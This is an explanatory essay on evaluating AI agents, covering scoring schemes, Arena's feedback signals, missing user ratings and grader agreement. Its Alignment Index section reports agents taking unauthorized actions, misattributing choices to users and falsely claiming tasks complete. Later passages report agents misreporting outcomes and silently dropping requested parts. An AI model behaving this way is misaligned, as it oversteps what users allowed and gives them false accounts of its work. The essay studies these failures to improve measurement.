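Evaluators who grade with code still have to choose between partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring. In the original Agents' Last Exam results, the Codex harness with GPT-5.5 did best overall, completing 24.0 percent of the tasks. It completed none of the hardest group but earned 11.2 percent in partial credit there. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the current version has 122 public tasks, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9 percent completed and 77.4 percent partial credit. The set of tasks has changed, so the rise from 24.0 percent isn't a precise measure of progress.

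### What a client would accept

For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues tried writing a rubric for each freelance project and gave up on the idea. They found that a deliverable could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Instead, an evaluator reads the client's brief, looks through the freelancer's files and the agent's, and gives one of three verdicts, with written reasons (the last two count as successes):

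1. The agent's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's or is of much lower quality, and a reasonable client wouldn't accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the same standard and is better overall.

In a later example, a project asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. The image would have met a criterion like "includes a realistic image of the bathroom", but an evaluator who opens the 3D file sees that the client couldn't use it.

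The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 15.8 percent by July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 had the top score. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. At least some of the rise up to July may come from how the testers ran the agents. By July, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized its work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models tested in that round, because it costs more to run.

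In the original study, the evaluators agreed with each other more than 94 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that they shared a standard, because almost all the work was bad. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5 percent of the projects at random would agree 95 percent of the time. At an acceptance rate of 41 percent, they would agree only about half the time, so the same level of agreement would now be much stronger evidence.

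Work that is slightly worse than the freelancer's may still be usable, as with GPT-5's losing deliverables on GDPval, but none of the three verdicts covers that case. If evaluators count such work as a failure, the score understates how much of the agents' work clients would accept.

A pass-or-fail verdict also doesn't show how much is wrong. An agent that omitted one bathroom dimension and an agent that delivered an empty file both fail, though a client would ask the first for a quick correction. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require interaction with the client, so no agent gets the chance to make such a correction. The finance director, by contrast, could return the budget memo with a note about the rent and have a corrected version within minutes.

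## Feedback from people using agents for their own work

Evaluators can learn from live feedback, which is the corrections, complaints, praise, button clicks and downloads of people using an agent for their own work. For example, a finance director returns the budget memo with a note about the rent because she needs the memo, not because someone pays her to grade it. These people know what they wanted, and most of their feedback takes them no extra effort. But many never say how the work turned out, and those who do may not be typical. Arena's leaderboard for agents, Agent Arena, relies on live feedback and shows both its advantages and its problems.

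### One agent, chosen at random

In Arena's Agent Mode, a user describes a job, uploads any files and gets one agent instead of two. According to Arena, the site chooses the model at random and doesn't reveal its name, even after the user gives feedback. The agent can run commands, search the web, write files and ask the user questions. A session sometimes lasts hundreds of turns. Arena then searches the trace for signals, such as a click on "approve" or a message complaining about the result.

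If users chose their own models, people with hard problems might pick the strongest one, which would lower its score. Choosing the model at random gives each one roughly the same mix of easy and hard jobs, and of patient and impatient users. Arena can therefore treat the sessions as an experiment, a method it calls causal tracing.

The one exception to the random choice is that the system may switch to another model when a response is about to fail and leave a session broken, so that the user can continue. This complicates the scoring, because crediting the whole session to the original model would give it credit for the other model's work, while dropping the session would leave one of the original model's worst results out of its score.

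### From sessions to a score

Arena calculates a score for each signal separately. Let *Y*ᵢ be the outcome of session *i*, for example 1 if the user confirms success and 0 if the user reports failure. *T*ᵢ is the model that ran the session, and *p*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that the site would choose model *t* for it. The baseline is a fixed mix of models in which model *t* has the share *q*(*t*), usually the same for every model. Each session gets the weight

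wᵢ = q(Tᵢ) / pᵢ(Tᵢ),

and the estimated effect of model *t* is

τ̂(t) = (Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, over sessions with model t) − (Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, over all sessions).

In words, a model's score is its average outcome minus the average outcome the site would get if it chose all models equally often. The weights correct for the site choosing some models more often than others. Here is an invented example with three models, each with a baseline share of one third:

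| Model | Chance of being chosen | Sessions | Successes | Weight per session | Weighted successes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 200 | 140 | 2/3 | 93.3 | +20 points |
| B | 25% | 100 | 50 | 4/3 | 66.7 | 0 |
| C | 25% | 100 | 30 | 4/3 | 40 | −20 points |

The weighted successes add up to 200 and the weights to 400, so the baseline is 50 percent. Without weights it would be 220 out of 400, or 55 percent, and B would seem below average only because the site chose A so often.

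Arena calls this score net improvement. It depends on which other models are on the site. If a fourth model with a 90 percent success rate joins the example, the baseline rises to 60 percent and A's score drops from +20 to +10, though A's success rate hasn't changed. B and C also lose ten points, so the order of the three doesn't change.

At the June launch, Arena ranked 18 models and gave GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort a score of +10.7 percent. By 13 August, Arena (2026) ranked 49 models, and that score had fallen to +7.7 percent. Stronger competitors can't explain the whole drop, because they would raise the baseline and lower all scores equally, yet the entry listed simply as GPT-5.5 fell only from +7.5 to about +6.4 percent. Chance may have contributed, and so may changes in what people asked for, since Arena gives recent sessions more weight.

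The estimator can also handle agents with several interchangeable parts. If Arena also chose the harness and tools at random, each session's weight would be the product of the weights for its parts, and Arena could estimate the effect of each part separately. So far Arena ranks only the main model, which decides which tools to call, so the scores apply to models running in Arena's own harness.

### The signals and how they changed

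Arena launched with five signals and by November used four. The overall score gives each signal equal weight.

| Signal at launch in June 2026 | What it measured | In November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | Kept as Task Completion |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether explicit praise in the user's messages outnumbers explicit complaints | Kept |
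| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | Scores every turn that Arena can judge, not just those after a correction |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needs after a mistake in bash, a command-line program, with a penalty for giving up | Replaced by Bash Reliability, based on the share of commands that fail through the agent's own mistake |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | No longer counted |

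If the analyst writes "this is exactly what I needed" about her budget memo, that counts as praise, while "You misread the file, use the July budget" counts as a correction.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains why the original steerability score was misleading. Suppose users correct one agent 20 times in 100 turns and accept 16 of its fixes. They correct another agent four times and accept two. The first agent scores 80 percent and the second 50 percent, though the second made far fewer mistakes and left fewer unresolved. Since 30 September, a turn that needs no correction also counts in the agent's favor, and repeated corrections count more heavily against it than a single correction it resolves immediately.

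Bash recovery had the same flaw, because it was measured only in sessions where a command had failed. An agent that never made a mistake got no credit. The signal also counted any later successful command as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the failed one. The simple rules used to detect failures sometimes flagged a search that correctly found nothing, or missed an error hidden in a chain of commands. On 12 October, Arena replaced the rules with an AI judge that assesses what each command was for, what happened and who was at fault.

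These changes moved many models up or down the ranking for the affected signal, even though the models had not changed. Arena said it would recalculate older scores under the new definitions, which is necessary for comparing September's scores with November's.

The equal weighting of the signals also matters. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covers about 1.06 million sessions and 69 models, and by November it gave scores in index points instead of percentages. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort led with 1,487 points, 107 more than Claude Opus 5.5. But in the separate ranking for Task Completion, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1,346 points, Fable 5.2 had 1,338 and Opus 5.5 had 1,334, so Fable's overall lead comes from the other three signals. Fable's median cost was $33.11 per task, compared with $8.38 for Sonnet, and its median task took an hour. Someone who cares mainly about whether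 users say the job is done would have little reason to pay four times as much for Fable.

Arena has a separate Work Index for knowledge work. Failed commands matter to an analyst mostly because they waste time and money. If her memo is right, she may not mind that the agent mistyped three commands, but Arena's overall score gives Bash Reliability as much weight as her verdict on the memo.

Downloads are not among the four signals, though users made more than 50,000 in one week. They are hard to interpret because someone may download a finished memo to send it out or to check it, and Arena also offers a special download link for rescuing files from an unusable session.

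### What people use it for

Arena counted 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions during one week around the launch:

| Type of work | Share of tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 17.5% | 28,100 |
| Research and lookup | 10.8% | 17,300 |
| Planning and brainstorming | 10.6% | 17,000 |
| Images and video | 10.2% | 16,400 |
| Creating documents | 9.1% | 14,600 |
| Debugging code | 8.9% | 14,300 |
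| Chitchat | 6.8% | 10,900 |
| Education and tutoring | 5.7% | 9,100 |
| Creative writing | 5.3% | 8,500 |
| Everything else | 15.1% | 24,200 |

Arena had about eleven times as many document tasks as GDPval had tasks in total. But Arena can't vouch that its tasks are professional work the way OpenAI can for GDPval's, which professionals drew from their own jobs. Arena describes its users as people doing their jobs. Some clearly are, but the long sessions it chose as examples include a Minecraft server, a movie watchlist and a tracker for a child's screen time, as well as a financial research system and an autopilot for an underwater vehicle. About a quarter of the sessions used no tools, which made them closer to ordinary chatbot conversations.

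The site also makes some office work awkward. In November, its list of accepted uploads included PDFs, images, plain text and CSV tables, but not Word or Excel files. The analyst could upload her ledger export as a CSV file, but not last month's workbook with its formulas. But she could give the agent access to the emails, since Arena's *Product Changelog* says users have been able to connect Gmail, Google Drive and their calendars since 27 October.

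The traces also show how people hand over work, which tests with a single fixed request can't show. In 45 percent of opening messages, the user handed off a whole deliverable, and in another 14 percent the user let the agent run autonomously. Only 28 percent asked for advice. After seeing the first response, half of the users took back some control, while 22 percent handed over more.

Agents often sounded firm when users corrected them, but they declined to make the change only 2.7 percent of the time. Users usually want this compliance. But if the analyst has forgotten the facilities manager's email and tells the agent to put the rent back in October, an agent that obeys may get a good steerability score for making the memo wrong, while one that objects risks a complaint.

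### Failures that users may not notice

For the Alignment Index, which it launched on 8 October, Arena looks in the traces for behavior that a user might not have noticed or might not think to report. The index has three signals, which could all occur in work on the budget memo:

- Unauthorized action means going beyond what the user asked for or allowed. The agent moves the rent invoice in the ledger when the analyst asked only for a memo.
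- False attribution means attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts. The agent writes "as you requested, I used the original budget" when the analyst had asked for the July revision.
- Deceptive completion means claiming that a task is complete when it isn't. The agent says it has checked every invoice against the emails but never opened the emails.

The first index covered 27 models and was based on 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. Arena found that newer generations of models did better, but that even the best still failed in ways that had real consequences.

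Deceptive completion can also distort the other signals. A user who believes the agent's claim may click "approve" and thank it, which raises both Task Completion and Praise vs. Complaint. This is a realistic risk, because when an opening request at launch had several explicit parts, agents covered all of them 58 percent of the time, left one incomplete in 34 percent of cases and silently dropped one in 8 percent.

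Comparing models on serious failures takes many sessions because these failures are rarer than ordinary complaints. If the 90,000 sessions were evenly divided, each model would have about 3,300. A model that takes an unauthorized action in 1 percent of its sessions would do so about 33 times, and the margin of error on that rate would be roughly 0.3 percentage points either way. The index could therefore easily separate that model from one with a rate of 3 percent, but not from one with a rate of 1.3 percent.

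The harm also varies a lot within each signal. Deleting an unneeded temporary file and deleting the only copy of the ledger can both count as unauthorized actions, so a buyer would need to know both how many failures there were and how serious they were.

### When only some users answer

Most of Arena's sessions could go well or badly without users clicking anything to report it. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60 of 100 sessions. Users of the first agent report 30 percent of its successes and 60 percent of its failures. That gives 18 successes and 24 failures, so its success rate appears to be 18/42, or 43 percent. Users of the second agent report half of both, which gives 30 successes and 20 failures, so its success rate appears to be 60 percent. The second agent appears 17 points better even though both succeed equally often.

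If users report a share *r*₁ of successes and a share *r*₀ of failures, then

apparent odds of success = true odds × (r₁ / r₀).

The first agent's true odds of success are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Its users are half as likely to report a success as a failure, so its apparent odds are 0.75, or a success rate of 43 percent.

If the ratio of *r*₁ to *r*₀ were the same for every agent's users, all the success rates would be wrong but the ranking would still be right. Choosing models at random makes each agent's users similar when the session starts, but it doesn't guarantee equal ratios, because users decide whether to click after seeing what the agent does. One agent may deliver a finished file and stop, so satisfied users take the file and leave, while dissatisfied ones stay to complain. Another may end each turn by asking whether everything looks right, which could prompt more satisfied users to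 click. Agent Mode asks for feedback when a task is complete, but users who already have what they need can close the page.

More traffic doesn't help either. With 10,000 sessions and the same reporting habits, the first agent would get 4,200 reports and an apparent success rate of 43 percent, with a margin of error of only 1.5 points. The true rate of 60 percent would be far outside that margin. The reports alone show only that the true success rate is between 18 and 76 percent, because in the 100 sessions, 18 users reported success, 24 reported failure and 58 said nothing.

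This resembles the flaw in Arena's steerability and bash recovery metrics, which at first counted only cases where something had gone wrong. Arena could fix the metrics because the traces also contain the turns and commands that went well, but a trace usually doesn't record what a user thought of a memo after closing the page.

The evaluators could contact a random sample of the 58 silent users. If everyone in the sample replied, about 72 percent should report success, because 42 of the 58 sessions succeeded. Adding 72 percent of 58 to the 18 known successes gives the correct total of 60. In practice some people would ignore the follow-up too, but publishing each model's response rate would at least show readers how much feedback is missing.

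Missing answers also affect research on which kinds of work AI does well. For *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft studied 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, a free public chatbot. As one measure of success, they compared the share of thumbs-up ratings across work activities. If people rate writing when it's good but rate data analysis only when it annoys them, the chatbot will seem better at writing, relative to data analysis, than it is. The researchers also had a model judge whether the chatbot had completed each task. This doesn't depend on users giving ratings, but the model may misjudge.

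### Predicting the missing answers, or measuring something else

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) uses predictions to fill in missing ratings. The researchers compared versions of a coding agent in a deployment with more than 15,000 users, assigning different versions to different sessions. They used a model to predict the user's satisfaction from the record of a session, and combined its predictions with the ratings that users did give. The statistical method, called prediction-powered inference, takes the average prediction for unrated sessions and corrects it by the average error on rated ones:

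estimate = average prediction (unrated) + average of (rating − prediction) (rated).

This makes good use of a small number of ratings if the rated sessions resemble the rest, but it doesn't solve the problem with the first agent above. Suppose the model learns nothing useful and predicts a 50 percent chance of success for every session. The average correction is then 43 − 50, or −7 points, which brings the estimate back to 43 percent. A better model could get closer to the truth, but it would have to learn from ratings in which failures are overrepresented.

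Another solution is to choose an outcome that doesn't require an answer. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) tested a sales agent on visitors to 100 websites from May to September 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one version of the site and showed returning visitors the same version. In one comparison, they measured revenue per visitor with and without the agent, counting visitors who bought nothing and said nothing as zero revenue. In another, they compared the agent with a general-purpose model, giving both the same chat window, greeting and notice that the visitor was talking to an AI. They also checked the system by comparing groups that got the same treatment, and it passed on 98 of the 100 sites.

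Revenue is a clear outcome for a shop, though an agent could raise it by selling people things they later return. Most office work has no outcome that is so easy to count. In Agent Mode, the closest equivalent may be whether users merge the agent's code changes, which they can receive as a proposal after connecting a code repository. Merging takes more commitment than clicking "approve", and it shows that someone used the work, whereas an analyst who copies half the memo into an email leaves no record of using it.

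### What a panel of professionals could report

A recruited panel could provide that record. Professionals would agree to use agents for their normal work over several months, and report on every task, not just the ones they felt strongly about. They would register a task before learning which agent they had, and the evaluators would then assign an unnamed agent at random. Registering first means that a task still counts if the professional gives up on the agent after five minutes. For the budget memo, a report might look like this:

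| Question | When | The analyst's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How long would this take without an agent? | Before starting | 3 hours |
| Did you use the output? | When the task is finished | Yes, after changes |
| If not, why not? | When the task is finished | Not applicable |
| What did you change? | When the task is finished | Rewrote the recommendation and fixed two totals |
| How many minutes did you spend checking? | When the task is finished | 40 |
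| How many minutes did you spend fixing? | When the task is finished | 25 |
| Has anyone found an error since? | 30 days later | Yes, the $48,000 rent belonged to November |

These answers contain much more information than a click. The analyst might have approved the memo in October, and her approval would have been recorded as a success. She would have discovered the mistake only when she compared November's spending with the budget and saw that the budget left out rent. The follow-up should let people answer "none found", "haven't looked" or "don't know", because checking and finding no errors is different from not checking. Even then, some errors will remain undiscovered, and professionals may be satisfied with work that contains them.

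The reason for not using the output matters because a canceled meeting isn't the agent's fault. It also helps to record checking time separately from fixing time. Work that takes 40 minutes to check and needs no fixes may be correct but hard to verify, which calls for a different remedy than obvious mistakes do. The evaluators could also save the agent's memo and the version the analyst sent, so they wouldn't have to rely on her memory of what she changed. If the software recorded how long she had each file open, they could check her time estimates, though the record could include time she spent on the phone.

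Open traffic is much cheaper per task than a panel, which would need someone to recruit the professionals, pay them and remind them to finish their reports. Arena's users come for their own reasons, and Arena collects most signals automatically. It can also fund the system from its paid evaluation service, which had reached $100 million in annualized revenue according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

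Collecting this feedback still needn't be expensive compared with blind grading. Suppose 100 professionals each do five tasks a week for four weeks and spend five minutes on each report. That comes to 2,000 tasks and about 170 hours of reporting, compared with about 2,000 hours to grade a single model in GDPval. At the wages in OpenAI's estimates, five minutes of a professional's time costs about $4, so running an agent as expensive as Fable 5.2 on a task could cost more than the report. Checking and fixing the agent's work would add little to the cost, because the professionals would have to do it for their own work anyway.

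With ten agents, though, 2,000 tasks would give only 200 reports per agent. An agent with a 60 percent success rate would have a margin of error of about seven points, or somewhat more after accounting for each person contributing 20 tasks. Agent Mode handled 80 times as many tasks in a week. A panel of this size could distinguish good agents from poor ones, but it couldn't rank ten agents with similar success rates.

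Public websites and volunteer panels both use real tasks, but neither exactly reproduces ordinary work. An anonymous user of a public website may leave out confidential files or try something just for fun. A panelist can use an agent on her actual memo, if her employer allows it, but she knows that somebody will read her report. She may check more carefully than usual, which would increase the minutes she records and reduce the errors that reach the finance director. People who volunteer for such a panel may also like AI more than their colleagues do, or be better at using it.

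The biggest advantage of a panel is that the evaluators know who is answering and who isn't. They can confirm that someone who reports on budget memos is a financial analyst, and see whether agents do worse for junior analysts than for senior ones. They also know which reports are overdue. If 95 of 100 reports arrive, with 57 successes, the true success rate is between 57 and 62 percent. That range is 5 points wide, compared with 58 points in the example above, where 42 of 100 users answered.

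A small panel could help correct scores from open traffic. The evaluators could have some panelists use a site like Agent Mode, with its usual buttons, and compare their clicks with their full reports. Suppose panelists using one agent clicked after 30 percent of successes and 60 percent of failures. The evaluators could then divide that agent's apparent odds of success by 0.5, the ratio of those two rates, so apparent odds of 0.75 would become 1.5. They would have to calculate this ratio separately for each agent. Panelists may also click more often than other users because they know they are in a study.

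## Errors in professionals' judgments and how to reduce them

Two financial analysts comparing the agent's October memo with the human-written one may disagree about which is better. They may also both wrongly prefer the agent's because neither opened the email about the rent. Evaluators can see disagreement in their records and reduce its effect by adding graders, but a mistake that all the graders share doesn't show up in the verdicts, and adding graders can make its effect worse.

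### What 71 percent agreement means

GDPval's graders agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time, but that isn't the share of identical verdicts. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Agreement between two verdicts is scored 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are opposite, and one half if one is a tie and the other a win or a loss. Suppose three analysts compare the agent's October memo with the human's. One prefers the agent's, one prefers the human's, and one calls it a tie. The three possible pairs score 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so agreement is 33 percent even though no two analysts gave the same verdict. If overall agreement is 70.8 percent, anywhere from 42 to 71 percent of pairs could be identical, depending on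 how many pairs set a tie against a win or a loss.

Graders also agree sometimes by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures how much graders agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If there are no ties and each grader picks the agent half the time, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance. If they actually agree 71 percent of the time, kappa is (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.42.

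GDPval's 71 percent agreement between graders would be a much worse result for a stronger agent. If each grader picks the agent 85 percent of the time, chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 percent, so graders who agree 71 percent of the time agree less often than they would by chance. GDPval's figure comes from 2025 models, the best of which won or tied less than half the time, so evaluators can't assume it holds for today's agents. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models, whose work is easiest to tell from a professional's. But chance agreement is also high when a model nearly always loses, as in the original Remote Labor Index results.

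Patwardhan and colleagues didn't report kappa because their verdicts have an order, in which a tie falls between a win and a loss. Weighted kappa can account for this order by using their agreement formula for both observed and chance agreement. For example, if graders give an agent 40 percent wins, 10 percent ties and 50 percent losses, chance agreement is 51 percent. Observed agreement of 70.8 percent then gives a kappa of about 0.40, close to the value in the simple case.

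### More graders or more tasks

Suppose one of every two memos really is better, and graders make mistakes independently and equally often. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability *a*,

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71,

which makes *a* about 0.82. The majority of three such graders would be right 92 percent of the time, and the majority of five 96 percent.

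That helps with a single memo, but it does less for a benchmark score. Graders of the same memo see the same strengths and faults, so the third grader often repeats what the first two said. With *n* tasks, *k* graders per task and a correlation ρ between two graders' verdicts on the same task, the verdicts are worth

n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. In the simple two-way case, ρ equals kappa, or 0.42. For an agent that wins about half the time and produces one deliverable per task, the margins of error are:

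| Tasks | Graders per task | Verdicts | Worth this many independent verdicts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 1 | 220 | 220 | 6.6 points |
| 220 | 3 | 660 | 359 | 5.2 points |
| 220 | 9 | 1,980 | 454 | 4.6 points |
| 660 | 1 | 660 | 660 | 3.8 points |
| 660 | 3 | 1,980 | 1,076 | 3.0 points |

Even with unlimited graders, the margin of error for 220 tasks would stay at 4.3 points, because a different set of 220 tasks would give a different score.

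New tasks take more time than extra verdicts, however. Suppose testers have 220 tasks with one grader each. At GDPval's averages of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to grade it, adding two graders per task would take about 800 hours and cut the margin to 5.2 points. The same hours would be enough for about 93 new tasks, not counting the time to write and review them, and would cut the margin to 5.5 points. Extra graders are therefore slightly better for testing a single model. But testers can reuse tasks across models. With ten models, the extra graders would take 8,000 hours, enough for about 320 new tasks, which would cut each model's margin to 4.2 points.

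The table also assumes that no grader judges many of the tasks, since one person's habits affect all of her verdicts.

### When a disagreement isn't a mistake

Two graders can read an agent's memo correctly and still judge it differently. One may prefer it because it recommends a hiring freeze, while the other marks it down for that recommendation because analysts at her company supply the figures and leave decisions to the director. Adding graders would show how common each view is but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

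Evaluators can check whether a disagreement is a mistake by showing each grader the other's reasons. A grader who says "I missed that email" made an error, while one who has read the email and keeps her verdict probably has a different standard. Evaluators can also give a grader the same pair again a few weeks later. If she reverses her verdict without learning anything new, she is inconsistent. Without such tests, evaluators can't tell how many of the original verdicts were wrong, even knowing that 23 percent of new ratings favored GPT-5's losing deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this figure is roughly in line with their graders' usual disagreement.

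An agent can score 60 percent because every grader prefers its work on the same 60 of 100 tasks, or because 60 percent of graders prefer its work on each task. In the first case, a company thinking of buying the agent should find out which tasks the agent does well. In the second, it should find out what its own managers want. The company can't tell which case it is in from a published average, so evaluators should also publish how the graders split on each task.

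Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, show how far a user's standard can differ from a benchmark's. They gave nine models the same web tasks in the words of different users, all played by a language model. In one hiring task, the simulated user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer, so it failed the automatic check, but the user gave it 5 out of 5. Of the 646 runs for these users that met every requirement of the original task, only 62.7 percent received the top rating, compared with 84.1 percent of fully successful runs when the agent got the original instructions.

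### When graders agree and are wrong

A majority vote works only if most graders are likely to be right. If each grader has a 70 percent chance of missing the rent email, a majority vote among three graders will miss it 78 percent of the time, and a vote among five will miss it 84 percent of the time.

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) found that people rating AI customer service agents' conversations agreed closely with one another, but their ratings didn't indicate whether the agents had succeeded. A language model played the customers of an airline and a shop, and the agents tried to help them. Three lay people, rather than customer service professionals, then read 150 of the conversations and rated them from 1 to 7 without knowing whether the agent had done what the customer needed. The researchers determined that separately, mostly with a program that checked the resulting database.

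The three raters gave 40 of the 150 conversations a satisfaction rating of at least 5. The agent had failed in 57.5 percent of these 40 (23 conversations) and in 57.3 percent of all 150, so the researchers could not tell from a good rating whether the customer's problem was solved. With only 40 conversations, the 57.5 percent has a margin of error of about 15 points, but across all 150, ratings and success had a slightly negative correlation of −0.15. Ratings of clarity, respect and helpfulness were no more informative. One conversation that broke off mid-task got 4.6 out of 7, the highest human rating for any agent the researchers had deliberately weakened.

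Yet the raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement. These lay readers appear to have agreed more than GDPval's professionals did, though the scales and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. The readers were probably all responding to the same polite, fluent messages.

Bodhwani and colleagues didn't test real customers, who would eventually notice that the refund hadn't arrived, or airline employees, who might have known which sentence to distrust. Their result is a warning about people who judge an agent's work from its conversation, such as someone who approves the budget memo after reading only the agent's summary.

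### Ratings before and after seeing the result

Li and colleagues had agents do tasks such as sending an email or booking a stay on copies of real websites. They asked simulated users whether the task was done when the agent delivered its answer, and again after showing them what had changed on the site. Of 800 runs that failed the automatic check, the users considered 56 percent done at delivery and 27 percent after seeing the changes.

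Not all of those 56 percent were mistakes. The researchers examined the 343 failed runs in which the same model had done better with the original instructions. In 138 of them, the user had asked the agent to stop early, for example to review a draft, and the agent had correctly done so. In the other 205, users considered the task done in 55 percent of the runs where the agent misreported the outcome and 41 percent of the runs where it didn't.

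These figures fit what one would expect of people, who can't know that an agent never sent an email until they check the outbox. But GPT-5.6 Terra played every user, so the study measures how a language model revises its ratings. A busy person might not look carefully at the changes, or might have checked the outbox without being asked. Li and colleagues say that simulated ratings can't replace feedback from real users.

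### Feeling faster with AI

People can also misjudge their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomized trial by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. The trial included 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each of 246 tasks. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward, they thought it had cut their time by 20 percent, but tasks had taken 19 percent longer with AI.

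The professionals in the trial were judging their own work, which they had just finished, and they could still be 39 points off. An analyst's statement that an agent saved her an hour is therefore weak evidence. The tools in the trial, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor, are long out of date, so we can infer little about current agents from the slowdown itself.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but better tools made it harder to run. METR's February follow-up (2026) covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a 95 percent interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true time savings are probably larger. Some developers refused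 to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI saves 50 percent of the time on a third of a developer's tasks and 5 percent on the rest, and all tasks take equally long without AI. The true saving is 20 percent. If the developer submits only the other two-thirds, the trial will measure a saving of only 5 percent. The developers also had trouble recording their hours, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran.

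A survey avoids these problems but brings back the misjudgment. In May, METR (2026) published answers from 349 technical workers, half of whom said that AI made them at least three times as fast. When they were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The difference would make sense if people use AI to build things like an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but nobody much needed. METR also examined seven people whose answers to at least two of the questions implied a tenfold gain in value. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

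METR's newest design keeps the random assignment but gives everyone the same task and access to an AI model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Participants didn't have to work without AI, choose which tasks to submit or estimate a speedup. But the pilot covers only one task, and because it compares two models, it doesn't show how much time either saves compared with working without AI.

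### Confidence in work that looks finished

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an agent for a task the company had given to job applicants. The professionals, who included designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that doesn't record who left.

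The instructions mentioned this gap. An agent given only the instructions typically fills it by inventing a rule for who left, based on factors such as working hours, and then trains a model to predict the result from those same factors. The model appears to be over 90 percent accurate, but it only reproduces the agent's rule. Fifteen participants submitted a notebook with a working model. Eleven of the notebooks had this flaw, and none of the eleven participants noticed it.

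People who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their work afterward (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better. Participants' own accounts of how they work weren't reliable either. Of the 12 with less data-science experience, seven were less involved in the session than they had said they are when working with an agent, and none were more involved. An analyst may likewise report that she reviews every memo thoroughly when she only skims them.

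The participants who understood their own notebooks best had completed 30 percent of the required work on average, compared with 76 percent for the others. If they had been given more than half an hour, the careful participants might have finished, and more of the others might have found the flaw. The study covered only twenty people from one company doing one task, so it can't show how common such mistakes are. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

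### What the remedies cost

People who rate the work again after using it, as in the 30-day follow-up for a panel of professionals, have a chance to discover what was wrong with it, though their ratings come later and some people don't answer. Nobody uses the memos in a benchmark, but the evaluators could show graders some of what a user would learn later, such as the director's questions, and let them revise their verdicts. That takes more preparation for each task and more of the graders' time.

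Evaluators can measure how much graders miss by putting known mistakes into some deliverables and counting how many the graders find. Ma and colleagues did something similar in an exercise without AI, where participants reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed analysis. Seventy percent noticed that the analysis wrongly left out people who hadn't adopted the tool it was about. Nobody noticed that the text discussed what a negative relationship would mean when the reported correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero. Noticing this required comparing the text with the numbers.

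The catch rate can also correct a reported error rate:

estimated error rate = reported error rate / catch rate.

If graders report serious errors in 6 percent of memos and catch 8 of 20 planted ones, the estimated share of memos with serious errors is 6 / 0.4, or 15 percent. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 19 to 61 percent, which puts the share between 10 and 32 percent. The correction also works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Including one altered deliverable for every ten comparisons would add about 200 hours to a GDPval-sized evaluation, plus the time professionals need to invent believable mistakes. Graders who know about the planted errors may also look harder than usual.

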